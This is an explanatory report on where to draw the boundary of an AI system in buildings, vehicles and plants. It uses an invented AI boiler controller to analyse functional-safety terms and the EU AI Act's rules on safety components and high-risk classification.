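# Where to draw the boundary of an AI system in a building, vehicle or industrial plant

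## The parts of an AI-controlled installation and the terms used for them

In an AI-controlled installation, a trained AI model controls, or helps to control, machinery such as a building's heating, a car or a production line. The model itself only computes output numbers from input numbers. Sensors, controllers and motors connect it to the physical world, as do the people who choose the targets and step in when something goes wrong. The installation includes all of these, along with any protective devices at the site.

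Anyone who tests, audits or approves "the AI system" in a building, vehicle or industrial plant, or blames it for an accident, has to decide how much of the installation the phrase covers. The boundary is the line between the AI system and its surroundings. Laws, technical standards and test methods put it in different places. The choice matters because a model can work as its makers intended inside a dangerous installation.

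### A boiler plant and its control loop

In this invented example, gas boilers heat a large building, and their burners mix gas with air. Excess air carries heat up the chimney, but too little air makes the gas burn incompletely and give off carbon monoxide, which is poisonous. The mixture that uses the least fuel is close to the dangerous one, so conventional controls keep a wide margin of extra air. The owner has bought a learning controller that saves fuel by continually adjusting the gas-air ratio and running with a thinner margin.

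The plant works as a control loop, a circuit in which measurements lead to actions and the actions change the next measurements:

1. Sensors measure the oxygen in the flue gas, the water temperature and the heat that the building is drawing.
2. The AI model takes these readings and calculates a gas-air ratio.
3. The controller, an ordinary program that engineers wrote line by line, checks the ratio against fixed limits and converts it into positions for the gas valve and the air damper.
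4. Actuators, here small electric motors, move the valve and the damper.
5. The equipment responds. The flame changes, the flue gas changes with it, and a moment later the sensors register the result.
6. The operator, meaning the site staff and the organisation that employs them, sets the target temperature, watches the alarms and can switch to a fixed ratio by hand.

The vendor sells the model and the controller program together, in one cabinet, as "the AI controller".

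In a loop, a mistake in one part becomes the input of the next. Suppose the oxygen sensor ages and reads too high. The model, calculating correctly from that reading, cuts the air, and the flame gets too little. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) distinguishes between a fault, an error and a failure. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job, an error is a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the true one, and a failure is the loss of a required function or its performance in a way other than required. Here the ageing sensor is the fault, the false reading is the error, and the flame burning with too little air is the failure.

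The plant also has a separate burner safeguard, which cuts off the gas if the flame goes out or carbon monoxide rises too high. Site staff can bypass this safeguard for maintenance. The vendor retrains the model remotely and sends new versions over the network.

### Hazards, safe states and kinds of failure

The established engineering terms for the dangers in such a plant come from IEC 61508, a basic standard for functional safety across industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats its main definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. For example, gas that keeps flowing into a boiler after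 the flame has died is a hazard, and its ignition is a hazardous event.

The equipment under control is the machinery or plant itself, which in the example means the burners, boilers and pipework. Under a note to the definition, the control system is "separate and distinct" from this equipment, so IEC 61508 already has one boundary, between the boiler and the AI controller. Egawa and Mariani's diagram of the arrangement shows a control system driving the equipment, with safety functions in a separate box.

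A safety function is a function intended to bring the equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, in respect of one specific hazardous event. The burner safeguard performs two safety functions, one for flame loss and one for carbon monoxide. The safe state for both is with the gas valves closed and the burner off. A state that is safe in respect of one event may be unsafe in respect of another. For example, shutting down a boiler prevents it from exploding, but in a hard frost the building's pipes can then burst, and a safeguard against explosion does not protect against that.

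Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on the correct working of safety-related systems and other risk reduction measures. Those other measures can be non-technical, such as a site rule that somebody must stand by the boiler whenever the safeguard is bypassed, so functional safety can depend on people as well as equipment. Whether the AI controller could disable the safeguard or give it false information depends on segregation, which is the strength of the separation between the two.

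Failures come in two kinds, and the difference matters a great deal for anything that contains a trained model. A random hardware failure results from wear or breakage, such as a valve spring snapping. Engineers cannot predict when a particular spring will fail, but they can estimate a failure rate for springs in general, and a new spring restores the function. A systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause, and engineers can remove it only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. If the boiler model's training data contained no very cold mornings, the model may produce a bad ratio on every such morning, and replacing the computer will not fix the problem.

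According to the technical report, functional safety focused on random hardware failures until software took over more safety functions, then shifted towards systematic failures. Machine learning makes systematic failures harder to avoid. Engineers know a lot about avoiding them in conventional software, which is developed from a specification, but the behaviour of a learned function depends much more on the data.

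### Model, AI system, product and installation

The terms "AI model" and "AI system" have no settled definitions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 documents from regulators, standards bodies and others. It counts 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of a model, with some double counting. The paper also proposes its own definitions, which cover neural networks and were written mainly with large language models in mind. It defines a model as a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture needed to compute with them. An AI system is one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts.

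In the boiler plant, the fixed upper limit on the gas-air ratio affects what the burner does, but an engineer entered it and training never changed it, so by this test it belongs to the system and not to the model. Sun and colleagues treat a chatbot's standing instructions the same way.

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction. Recital 97 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system, so a file of parameters on the vendor's server is not yet one.

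Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. An AI system (1) is machine-based, (2) operates with some degree of autonomy, (3) may adapt after deployment, (4) has explicit or implicit objectives, (5) infers from its input how to generate outputs, (6) produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and (7) can thereby influence a physical or virtual environment. The boiler controller appears to fit this definition. A controller whose model never changed on site would fit equally well, because the third element is optional.

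On the Commission's reading, a recommendation becomes a decision once it takes effect automatically. The ratio the model produces is a recommendation if a technician reads it off a screen and sets the damper by hand, but a decision if the model is connected to the motors. Integration, the work of connecting the AI to sensors, controllers and machinery, can therefore change the legal description of the output without changing the model.

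It is also unclear how far the system extends into the machinery. The Commission counts processors, memory and input/output interfaces as part of the "machine", along with the software. An oxygen sensor could be an input interface or part of the surroundings. The guidelines give an AI-enabled robot arm as an example of an AI system in one paragraph, but in a later one they give a robot arm as an example of the physical objects that an AI system influences. The gas valve is therefore part of the system by the first example but not by the second.

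A vendor of fuel-saving controllers might also argue that its product falls outside the definition altogether. The Commission excludes some software that uses machine learning only to speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods, such as a satellite system that predicts traffic and allocates power and bandwidth accordingly. The argument looks weak, because the stated reason for the exclusion is that such software improves computational performance, whereas the boiler controller changes how a flame burns. But the satellite example is not so different, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the definition authoritatively. For the invented plant, we will assume that the controller qualifies as an AI system.

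Outside the law, the usual reference is the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989. Its Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs for a set of human-defined objectives. The definition does not include autonomy or inference. The standard has a separate term, "AI agent", for something automated that senses its surroundings, responds to them, and acts to achieve its goals. Because an agent senses and acts, it would be hard to call the boiler controller an agent while leaving out the sensors and the valve.

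In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose work lies behind many later definitions, listed sensors, "operational logic" and actuators as the three main elements of an AI system. Under that definition, Sun and colleagues note, a self-driving car's radar and engine would both be parts of the AI system. They also point out that the OECD's diagram allowed sensors and actuators to be human, so bank staff who act on a computer's credit score would be parts of an AI system too. Later OECD versions merged these elements for simplicity, which Sun and colleagues think made the line between model and system harder to find. The OECD wrote in 2024 that its definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility". The AI Act attaches legal duties to the term but defines it in nearly the same words.

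The two larger units are the product and the installation. A product is what a maker sells, such as an AI controller in its cabinet or a burner with the controller built in at the factory. An AI system may be a whole product or part of one. The installation is put together only on site, where contractors connect products from several makers and staff begin to run them.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, the vendor is the "provider", because it develops the AI system and markets it under its own name, and the organisation that runs the boilers is the "deployer". The Act's term "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers and distributors. From here on, this report uses "operator" in the ordinary engineering sense, to mean whoever runs the plant.

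### Who asks about the boundary

An AI evaluator, an AI auditor, a regulator and an accident investigator might come to the boiler room with the same question and want different things from the answer. The contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023) includes the first three as separate roles but has no entry for an accident investigator.

The boundary determines what an evaluator tests and what evidence an auditor requests. An evaluator can test the model alone by feeding it recorded sensor readings on a laptop, but testing the plant requires a live burner and someone to put out the flame deliberately. An auditor requests training records for the model, calibration certificates as well if the boundary includes the sensors, and a log of every bypass if it also includes the staff.

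Which rules a regulator applies depends on the boundary and, in part, on the vendor's own documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product must first be an AI system within Article 3(1). Its classification then depends heavily on the purpose the provider gives it in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A disclaimer that rules out high-risk uses does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. The vendor's description of its controller as a fuel saver therefore matters legally. According to a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system that serves solely to optimise performance does not fulfil a safety function. Fulfilling a safety function is one of the two ways to qualify as a "safety component" in law.

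The investigator works backwards from the damage to find what failed, which may be the model or something built around it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court located the fault in the system the developers had built, not in the underlying model.

For the boiler plant, there are four candidate boundaries:

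| Candidate boundary | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained parameters and architecture that turn readings into a gas-air ratio | The controller program and everything beyond it |
| The AI controller | The model, the program with its fixed limits, the computer and its input and output connections | Sensors, valves, burners, safeguard, people |
| The boiler plant | The AI controller, sensors, motors, valves, burners, boilers and the burner safeguard | Site staff, the vendor's retraining work |
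| The plant with its staff and vendor | All of the above, the people who run and maintain the plant, and the vendor's people who retrain the model | The gas supplier, the building's occupants |

Each candidate contains the one above it. The third adds the safeguard. The fourth adds the technician who can bypass the safeguard and the vendor's engineers, although the engineers remotely alter the model, which is the smallest unit.

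## When EU law counts an AI system as a safety component

Most of the duties in the AI Act fall on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Among other things, these providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. Whether an AI system that controls machinery is high-risk usually depends on whether it is a "safety component".

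An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as lifts and gas appliances. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, where point 2 is critical infrastructure.

The European Union's amending Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, revised the definition of a safety component, added paragraphs 1a, 1b and 1c to Article 6, and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date may go on selling the same type and model until it changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

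The European Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the amending regulation was signed into law. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. In September the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its AI Act help desk, still referred readers to the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft already covers some of the July changes, including the new dates and the new wording on safety functions, but not the three new paragraphs of Article 6. Its examples are still the best evidence of how the Commission interprets the rules, but they are not binding, and some now need to be checked against the amended text.

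### Two tests in one definition

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it meets either of two tests. It meets the purpose test if it fulfils a safety function for a product or an AI system. It meets the failure test if its failure or malfunctioning endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". The European Union's July amendment kept both tests and clarified that the purpose test depends on whether the provider intends the component to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

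This is looser than the safety function of IEC 61508, which is tied to a safe state and to one hazardous event. An AI system that monitors a burner for wear and requests an inspection does not bring anything to a safe state, but its purpose could well be to prevent harm. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, the Act's definition is independent of those in other laws, so a provider cannot avoid it by showing that lift or gas-appliance law defines "safety component" more narrowly.

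The purpose test relies on how the provider describes the system in its documents and marketing. The European Commission's examples include a camera system that detects a person in a robot's working area and stops the robot, and a system that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown. The draft also lists less direct functions, such as detecting abnormal behaviour, blocking a start-up, or supervising another system that performs a safety function. The boiler controller would probably meet this test if the vendor's brochure promised that it prevents carbon monoxide, but it would not if the brochure covered only fuel bills.

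The failure test leaves the provider less room to argue, because the evidence is the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail and the effects of failure. For the Commission, failures include wrong outputs, loss of function, drift, delays, and misclassifications that lead to hazardous control decisions. The cause may be a programming error or something external, such as input data in an unforeseen format. In the boiler plant, a false reading from the ageing oxygen sensor leads a correctly working model to a wrong ratio. If outside influences can make an AI system malfunction in the legal sense, the vendor gains little by arguing that the sensor lies outside the system's boundary.

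The test requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure, and the failure must increase a hazard, for example by putting a product into an unsafe state, preventing a protective response or enabling a hazardous operation. Psychological trauma can count, but lost money, a damaged reputation or an uncomfortable room does not.

### The product route and the outside assessment

Article 6(1) sets two conditions, and an AI system has to meet both:

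1. It is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product.
2. Under that law, the product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, meaning that an outside organisation checks whether it meets the legal requirements.

Annex I lists the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, medical devices and appliances that burn gas. It also covers machinery, but since July only a few articles of the AI Act apply to machinery directly. On the European Commission's reading, AI delivered as a software update, an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk, just like AI built in at the factory. The boiler vendor therefore cannot avoid that classification just by selling its cabinet separately from the boilers.

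EU product law sets out assessment procedures labelled A to H. Under procedure A, manufacturers check their own products, while the other procedures, used alone or in combination, involve an outside body at some stage. For certain products, including some toys, the manufacturer may use procedure A only if it follows harmonised standards, the European standards that give a presumption of compliance. The Commission treats these products as requiring third-party assessment even when the manufacturer uses procedure A, reasoning that the law has already singled them out for closer scrutiny.

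The amended Article 43(3) seems to presuppose the same thing, because it provides that a high-risk classification does not take the option away, which implies that some high-risk products have it. An AI system can therefore be high-risk because its product "requires" an outside assessment that never takes place. The manufacturer may use the option, however, only if harmonised standards or official common specifications also cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system itself. Most of those standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that one had been published, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and that the rest were still in development.

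Under the new Article 6(1c), a product no longer meets the condition if it needs outside assessment solely because of risks other than health and safety. The European Union's examples are the distribution of radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference that harms nobody.

Being a safety component is necessary but not sufficient for this part of the product route. The draft concludes that the AI in a smart thermostat covered by the Radio Equipment Directive would be a safety component if its failure could endanger health. But the Commission notes in the same chapter that the directive lets manufacturers assess the safety of radio equipment themselves, with no outside body and no compulsory standards. A thermostat covered by that directive alone would therefore appear to miss the assessment condition, even if its AI were dangerous.

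If the plant's boilers are gas appliances that need an outside assessment on safety grounds, the controller's classification depends on the two tests.

### Optimisers that can hurt people

Under Article 6(1a), AI systems used solely for non-safety-related aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control are not safety components. Under the exception in Article 6(1b), an optimiser is a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety".

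The draft has no discussion of these paragraphs, but several of its examples are optimisers or conveniences of just this kind:

| AI system | The provider's purpose | What a failure could do | Safety component, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion optimiser in a household gas appliance | Saving energy | Produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion, if the appliance's design allows it | Yes, if the design allows it |
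| Heating scheduler that learns household habits | Saving energy | Cause discomfort or higher bills | No |
| Smart thermostat | Comfort and saving energy | Usually the same as the scheduler | Usually not |
| Lift door controller | Efficient operation | Injure a passenger | Possibly |
| Lane assistance in a car | A better driving experience | Steer the car into a collision | Possibly |

Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) lead to the same answers, at least where people are in danger. Lane assistance sold as a convenience counts as a safety component under 6(1b), though 6(1a) may seem to exclude it, because a car that steers by itself at the wrong moment can kill someone.

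The boiler controller is most like the combustion optimiser. Its purpose is to save fuel, so it fails the purpose test in 6(1a), where the vendor would like to end the analysis. But the boiler runs with so little excess air that a wrong air-fuel ratio could cause carbon monoxide poisoning, so the controller still falls under 6(1b).

The European Commission made its combustion example conditional on the product's design, and this plant has a separate safeguard that shuts off the gas when carbon monoxide rises. The vendor can therefore reply that if the model fails, the building gets cold and nobody gets hurt. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the safeguard working, and site staff can bypass the safeguard for maintenance. The draft also counts causing a product to "enter or remain in an unsafe state" as endangerment. On a strict reading, the danger begins when the flame runs short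 of air, and the safeguard only ends it. The product chapter of the draft has no general rule on whether to judge an AI system with or without its backup in place.

A similar question arises inside the cabinet, where the ordinary controller program checks every ratio against fixed limits. If the boundary includes the whole cabinet, the vendor can count the limits as a safeguard, since they may stop a bad model output from reaching the gas valve. But then a mistake in the limits is also a failure of the AI system, even though the limits were not learned.

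Whether a thermostat counts as a safety component can depend on the building as well as the software. The Commission says that most smart home appliances will fall outside the definition, but adds in a footnote that thermostats may fall inside it, depending on their design and the foreseeable conditions of use, "in particular where children and vulnerable users are concerned". A heating scheduler that fails in January is a nuisance in an office but could make residents ill in a care home.

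#### Damage to property

Property appears in both of the tests in Article 3(14), but not in Article 6(1b). Suppose the scheduler switches off the heating in an empty office over a freezing holiday, and the pipes burst and flood the ground floor without hurting anyone.

The scheduler is a safety component under the failure test of Article 3(14), because its failure endangers property. Article 6(1a) excludes it if its sole use is to save energy, and Article 6(1b) does not bring it back in, because its failure does not endanger anyone's health or safety. A provider could reasonably argue that the scheduler is therefore not a safety component, since Article 6(1b) omits property and the new paragraphs are more specific than Article 3(14).

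The opposite argument relies on the words "non-safety related" in 6(1a). If safety includes the safety of property, as it does in Article 3(14), then a function that can flood a building is safety related, and 6(1a) does not exclude it. Recital 7 of the European Union's amending regulation supports this reading, because it describes the definition as targeting AI systems that could harm "persons or property". However, recitals explain a law and do not override its articles, and this one does not explain why 6(1b) is worded differently. Until the final guidelines or a court settles the point, the classification of AI that can damage only property is uncertain.

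### Critical infrastructure

The other route has no condition about outside assessment. According to the European Commission's draft, an AI system is high-risk under point 2 of Annex III if:

- the provider intends it to be a safety component;
- its use concerns the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity;
- the organisation that uses it is one that an EU country has identified as a "critical entity" under the 2022 directive on the resilience of such entities.

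McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, calls this "a narrow gateway". It is narrow for heating because it covers only district heating and cooling. A boiler house that heats its owner's building is not covered, however dangerous its controller may be. If the same boilers supplied a district network run by a designated company, the second and third conditions would be met.

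Under the condition about critical entities, the vendor could install identical controllers in two identical boiler houses, and one would be high-risk and the other not, because of who owns them. The vendor may not know this, because designations can be confidential. The Commission says that providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for every customer, and that a critical entity can demand compliance in its contract without giving the reason. This may work commercially, but a provider still sometimes cannot determine its own product's legal class from the information it is entitled to have.

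The draft also defines safety components more narrowly for infrastructure than in its chapter on products. An AI system qualifies "only if" it performs one of six safety functions, nearly all of which concern the direct protection of the infrastructure's physical integrity. Systems that merely support, inform, organise or optimise do not qualify. Assessors should also take account of any backup system that could prevent the damage. The list does not include the failure test, so a combustion optimiser in a district heating plant would apparently not be a safety component, even though its failure could release carbon monoxide. In the product chapter, the same kind of system is the Commission's main example of a safety component that has no safety function.

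This difference is hard to defend because Article 3(14) is a single definition for the whole Act. The July amendment makes it harder still, because Article 6(1a) applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", Article 6(1b) is an exception to 6(1a), and neither is limited to products. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a general overview on its website, also describes infrastructure safety components as ones whose failure could put citizens' lives and health at risk. That description explains why the law covers such systems and is not a legal test, so it deserves only a little weight, a good deal less than the wording of the articles.

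The Commission points out that a system outside the infrastructure category can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product. The district heating optimiser might therefore still qualify, but only if its boilers require an outside assessment, and the rules would then apply from August 2028 rather than December 2027.

An AI system used solely for cybersecurity is never a safety component of critical infrastructure, because a recital of the Act excludes it. But in the product chapter, the Commission says a cybersecurity component can qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

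### Where the draft's examples disagree

Providers will want to classify their systems by finding the nearest example in the guidelines. The infrastructure examples make this risky.

Predictive maintenance is, in principle, a safety function. The product chapter lists the detection of worn parts that could hurt someone if not replaced, and the infrastructure chapter includes nearly the same item among its six functions. Yet the European Commission's two examples of predictive maintenance in infrastructure, for roads and gas pipelines, are both out of scope. The Commission excludes the pipeline AI because it does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently. It excludes the road AI because the AI is one precaution among several and the infrastructure can function without it.

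Another road traffic example contradicts a rule one could draw from these reasons, that maintenance prediction counts only where a missed warning leads directly to harm, with nothing else to prevent it. An AI system that recognises heavy loads on weak bridges is in scope, although the Commission explains that operators can manage bridges and quays without it and compares it to an emergency button. In the earlier example, the Commission treats the same fact, that the infrastructure can be managed without the AI, as a reason to exclude it.

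Systems that detect problems without acting on them are also hard to classify. Robots that patrol heating plants are out of scope because they can only detect problems and cannot intervene. But a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water is in scope, as is an AI pressure sensor in a water network, and as described, neither of these intervenes either. A leak detector in the boiler house could therefore be classified either way, depending on whether it is compared to the robots or to the pressure sensor.

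The Commission's electricity examples put anomaly detection both in and out of scope. A system is in scope if it monitors an operating grid and supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, stability or shutdown. It is out of scope if it detects anomalies in an operating grid for a human operator to check. The Commission mentions that the excluded system's output may be used for future improvements, which could mean the system is for later analysis, but the next sentence of the example describes its work in almost the same words as the included example. Another excluded system warns the control centre of impending outages, which sounds very much like supporting decisions on grid stability.

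In road traffic, a system that adjusts traffic lights is in scope and a data platform that only analyses traffic flow is not, which makes sense. A real-time translation tool for drivers and control-room staff is also in scope, on the ground that good communication contributes to safety, but it is difficult to see how such a tool directly protects the physical integrity of a road. When the Commission explains why an intelligent traffic control system is in scope, it uses the failure test, which the chapter otherwise leaves out, and lists gridlock, blocked ambulances and more accidents at junctions as what would follow from a malfunction.

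The draft was written for consultation, and the final version may fix many of these examples. For now, a provider does better to start from the definition in Article 3(14), with Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b), than to rely on a system's resemblance to one example.

### Several AI systems connected together

The European Commission's draft has a rule to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk class by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. If several AI systems form part of a more complex one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision", they count as a single AI system for classification. The rule also covers AI agents that coordinate linked actions. A part that would be exempt under the Act on its own, for example because it only sorts documents, loses the exemption if the combined system influences key aspects of the decision.

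An exception covers "genuinely separable" parts. A provider must have put such a part into service independently, and the part must not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A linked system that does only procedural or preparatory work can also keep its exemption, as long as it does not structure or feed the outputs that influence a case.

Suppose the boiler vendor sold four AI systems. One forecasts the demand for heat, another corrects the oxygen reading for the sensor's age, and a third calculates the gas-air ratio from their outputs. The fourth writes a monthly energy report for the owner. If the rule applies, the first three are one system. The report writer can be treated as separate, as long as none of its output goes back into the control loop.

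But it is doubtful that the rule applies to physical control at all. The words "individual decision" suggest a decision about a person, which setting a gas-air ratio is not, and the draft's example of an individual case is an application for public benefits. In addition, the rule appears in the part of the draft on Annex III, and the product chapter has no similar rule.

However, the rule is one of the general rules for all eight areas of Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and it would be strange for a general rule to have no use in one of them. The extension to "linked actions" also fits machinery better than a benefits office. In its earlier guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the Commission treated a recommendation that takes effect automatically as a decision, which could describe a ratio sent straight to the valve. The better view is probably that the rule can apply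 to infrastructure control but was not written with it in mind, and that extending it to the product route would need another source.

The product route may not often need a rule on combined systems. If the sensor corrector fails, the ratio calculator receives a false oxygen value and starves the flame of air, so the corrector meets the failure test on its own. The rule would matter where failures are dangerous only in combination. For instance, small errors in the demand forecast and the oxygen correction might each be harmless but together push the ratio past the safe point. If an assessor examined the systems one at a time, none of them would look like a safety component.

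Even where the rule applies, it joins AI systems only to other AI systems, so connecting the valves, the burner and the separate safeguard to the AI system does not make them part of it. They are still relevant because the Commission wants a safety component evaluated as part of the safety assessment of the whole product, even if the provider sells the component separately.

### The case for a narrow and a wide reading

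The strongest support for a narrow reading is the legislators' stated reason for changing the definition. According to recital 7 of the European Union's amending regulation, the old wording was too unclear for providers to apply and risked extending the high-risk class beyond what the risks justify. Almost any controller connected to a machine could hurt somebody if it failed badly enough at the wrong moment, so an unlimited failure test would cover a great deal of ordinary industrial software. Before a sale, a provider can also establish a controller's purpose more easily than the effects of its failure, because the provider can read its own documents but may never see the building where the controller will run.

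The argument for a wide reading is that the hazard does not depend on the provider's intent. A burner that is short of air produces the same carbon monoxide whether the provider was trying to save fuel or prevent accidents. If only purpose counted, a provider could in effect choose its own legal class by changing its marketing material. In July, the legislators' declared aim was to make the definition more targeted, yet they kept the failure test in Article 3(14) and repeated it in Article 6(1b) as an exception to the new exclusion.

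Where people are in danger, the wide reading looks stronger, because it follows the articles, while the narrow one relies mainly on a recital and a Commission draft that predates the amendment. The narrow reading has more force on how likely the danger must be. Article 6(1b) covers systems whose failure "would" endanger health and safety, whereas the Commission's draft says "could". A provider may fairly argue that a remote chain of coincidences is not enough now, even if it was before.

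The boiler vendor therefore needs more than the model and the brochure to classify the controller. Somebody has to work out what the burner does when the ratio is wrong, how quickly carbon monoxide builds up, and where it goes.

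## What different regulators treat as the unit to be approved

The applicable law determines who carries out the examination and how much of the plant it covers. The unit examined is a boiler under EU product law, a type of car under vehicle law, and an entire industrial site, including its management, under the law on hazardous sites. The AI system is seldom approved on its own and is usually examined as part of something larger.

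### Two lists of product laws

Annex I of the AI Act divides the EU's product laws into two lists, and the list determines how the Act's requirements apply to a product. In the amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, Section A contains eleven laws, including those on lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. Section B contains nine, on motor vehicles, aviation, railways, ships' equipment and, since July, machinery.

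The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in a Section A product, but there is no separate AI examination. Under Article 43(3), the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the AI requirements become part of it. A notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated to assess products, would therefore examine a boiler controller's training data and logs as part of the boiler's assessment. Under the European Union's July amendment, bodies that already assess such products may also assess the AI if they have shown the necessary independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

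For products covered by Section B, Article 6(1) still classifies the AI as high-risk, but the usual high-risk duties do not apply. Instead, the manufacturer meets corresponding requirements that the EU has to write into the sectoral law.

The Act binds those who write the sectoral rules more firmly in some sectors than in others. For civil aviation, the amendment provides that the AI requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission makes certain rules. For machinery, the Commission must ensure by a fixed date that those requirements "are reflected". The aviation wording is much weaker, because an authority can take a requirement into account and still decide against it.

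The two lists may also become more similar. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements for Section A products because their own laws already protect people equally well.

### Machinery moves to Section B

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The regulation's basic unit is the machine, but a group of machines also counts as one machine if they are arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole. Whoever assembles a production line therefore has to assess the line as well as the machines in it.

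The unit can also be much smaller. Software that performs a safety function can be a product in its own right, as IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* also notes. If a safety component has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, the manufacturer must bring in a notified body, an outside examiner. If the manufacturer builds such a system into a machine and does not sell it separately, the notified body examines only that system. In a robot cell with a learned person detector, the notified body could therefore examine only the detector, while the manufacturer alone assesses the robot, the fence and how they work together.

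New health and safety requirements for high-risk AI must apply under the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The Commission adds them through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

That list does not include the AI Act's duties for deployers, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system. An organisation that runs a high-risk boiler controller would have those duties directly under the AI Act, because gas appliances are in Section A. A factory with an AI guard on a press would not, and would have to find its duties in workplace safety law instead.

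#### Duplicate assessment

The trade association DIGITALEUROPE campaigned to move every Section A law to Section B. Its *Q&A* (2026) argues that the maker of an industrial robot would otherwise have to run two conformity assessments on the same product. This overstates the burden, because Article 43(3) brings the AI requirements into the sectoral procedure, as the same document later acknowledges.

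Its other arguments are better. Even in a single procedure, a manufacturer has to meet two overlapping sets of requirements that define terms such as "safety component" differently. There may also be too few qualified assessors. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices intended to seek designation under the AI Act, though that figure doesn't cover machinery. The shortage of harmonised standards could also push manufacturers that normally assess their own products into paying for an outside assessment.

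DIGITALEUROPE, which lobbied for the change, estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that a typical small or medium-sized firm could save up to €600,000 in the first year. The German machinery makers' association VDMA also asked for the change, but would have preferred the original rules to a halfway solution.

#### Weaker or later requirements

Trade unions opposed the move. *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, a Social Europe article by writers from the European Trade Union Confederation, gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a person, with no record of whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI system. It argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's obligations and that the change leaves workers in a "two-year limbo". The union federation industriAll Europe also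 expects weaker and more fragmented protection.

The complaint about limbo is weak, because the AI Act's rules for high-risk products would not have applied before 2 August 2028. The complaint about content is partly right, because the Machinery Regulation does not regulate training data or bias as the AI Act does. But it does require self-evolving control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. That data might supply the missing record in the forklift example, but it is kept for authorities that request it, and a driver or safety representative may never see it.

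One of the opponents' main statistics is also weaker evidence about machinery than about other products. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the testing organisation TÜV AI.Lab found that 11 of the 12 laws then in Section A had no AI-specific requirements. The exception was probably the Machinery Regulation.

The best argument against the move is that the Commission might be late. In Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied to machinery automatically in August 2028, but in Section B they apply only once the delegated acts do. The European Union's amendment gives Parliament and the Council two months to object to such an act, which they can extend by another two, so the Commission would need to finish by about the end of March 2028 to be safe. There is reason to doubt that it will, because the standards bodies missed their first deadline for the EU's AI standards, in April 2025, and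 a second that August, according to the European Parliament's research note.

Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards, as they are published, to show that they comply. However, the union writers point out that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

### Vehicle approval before and after sale

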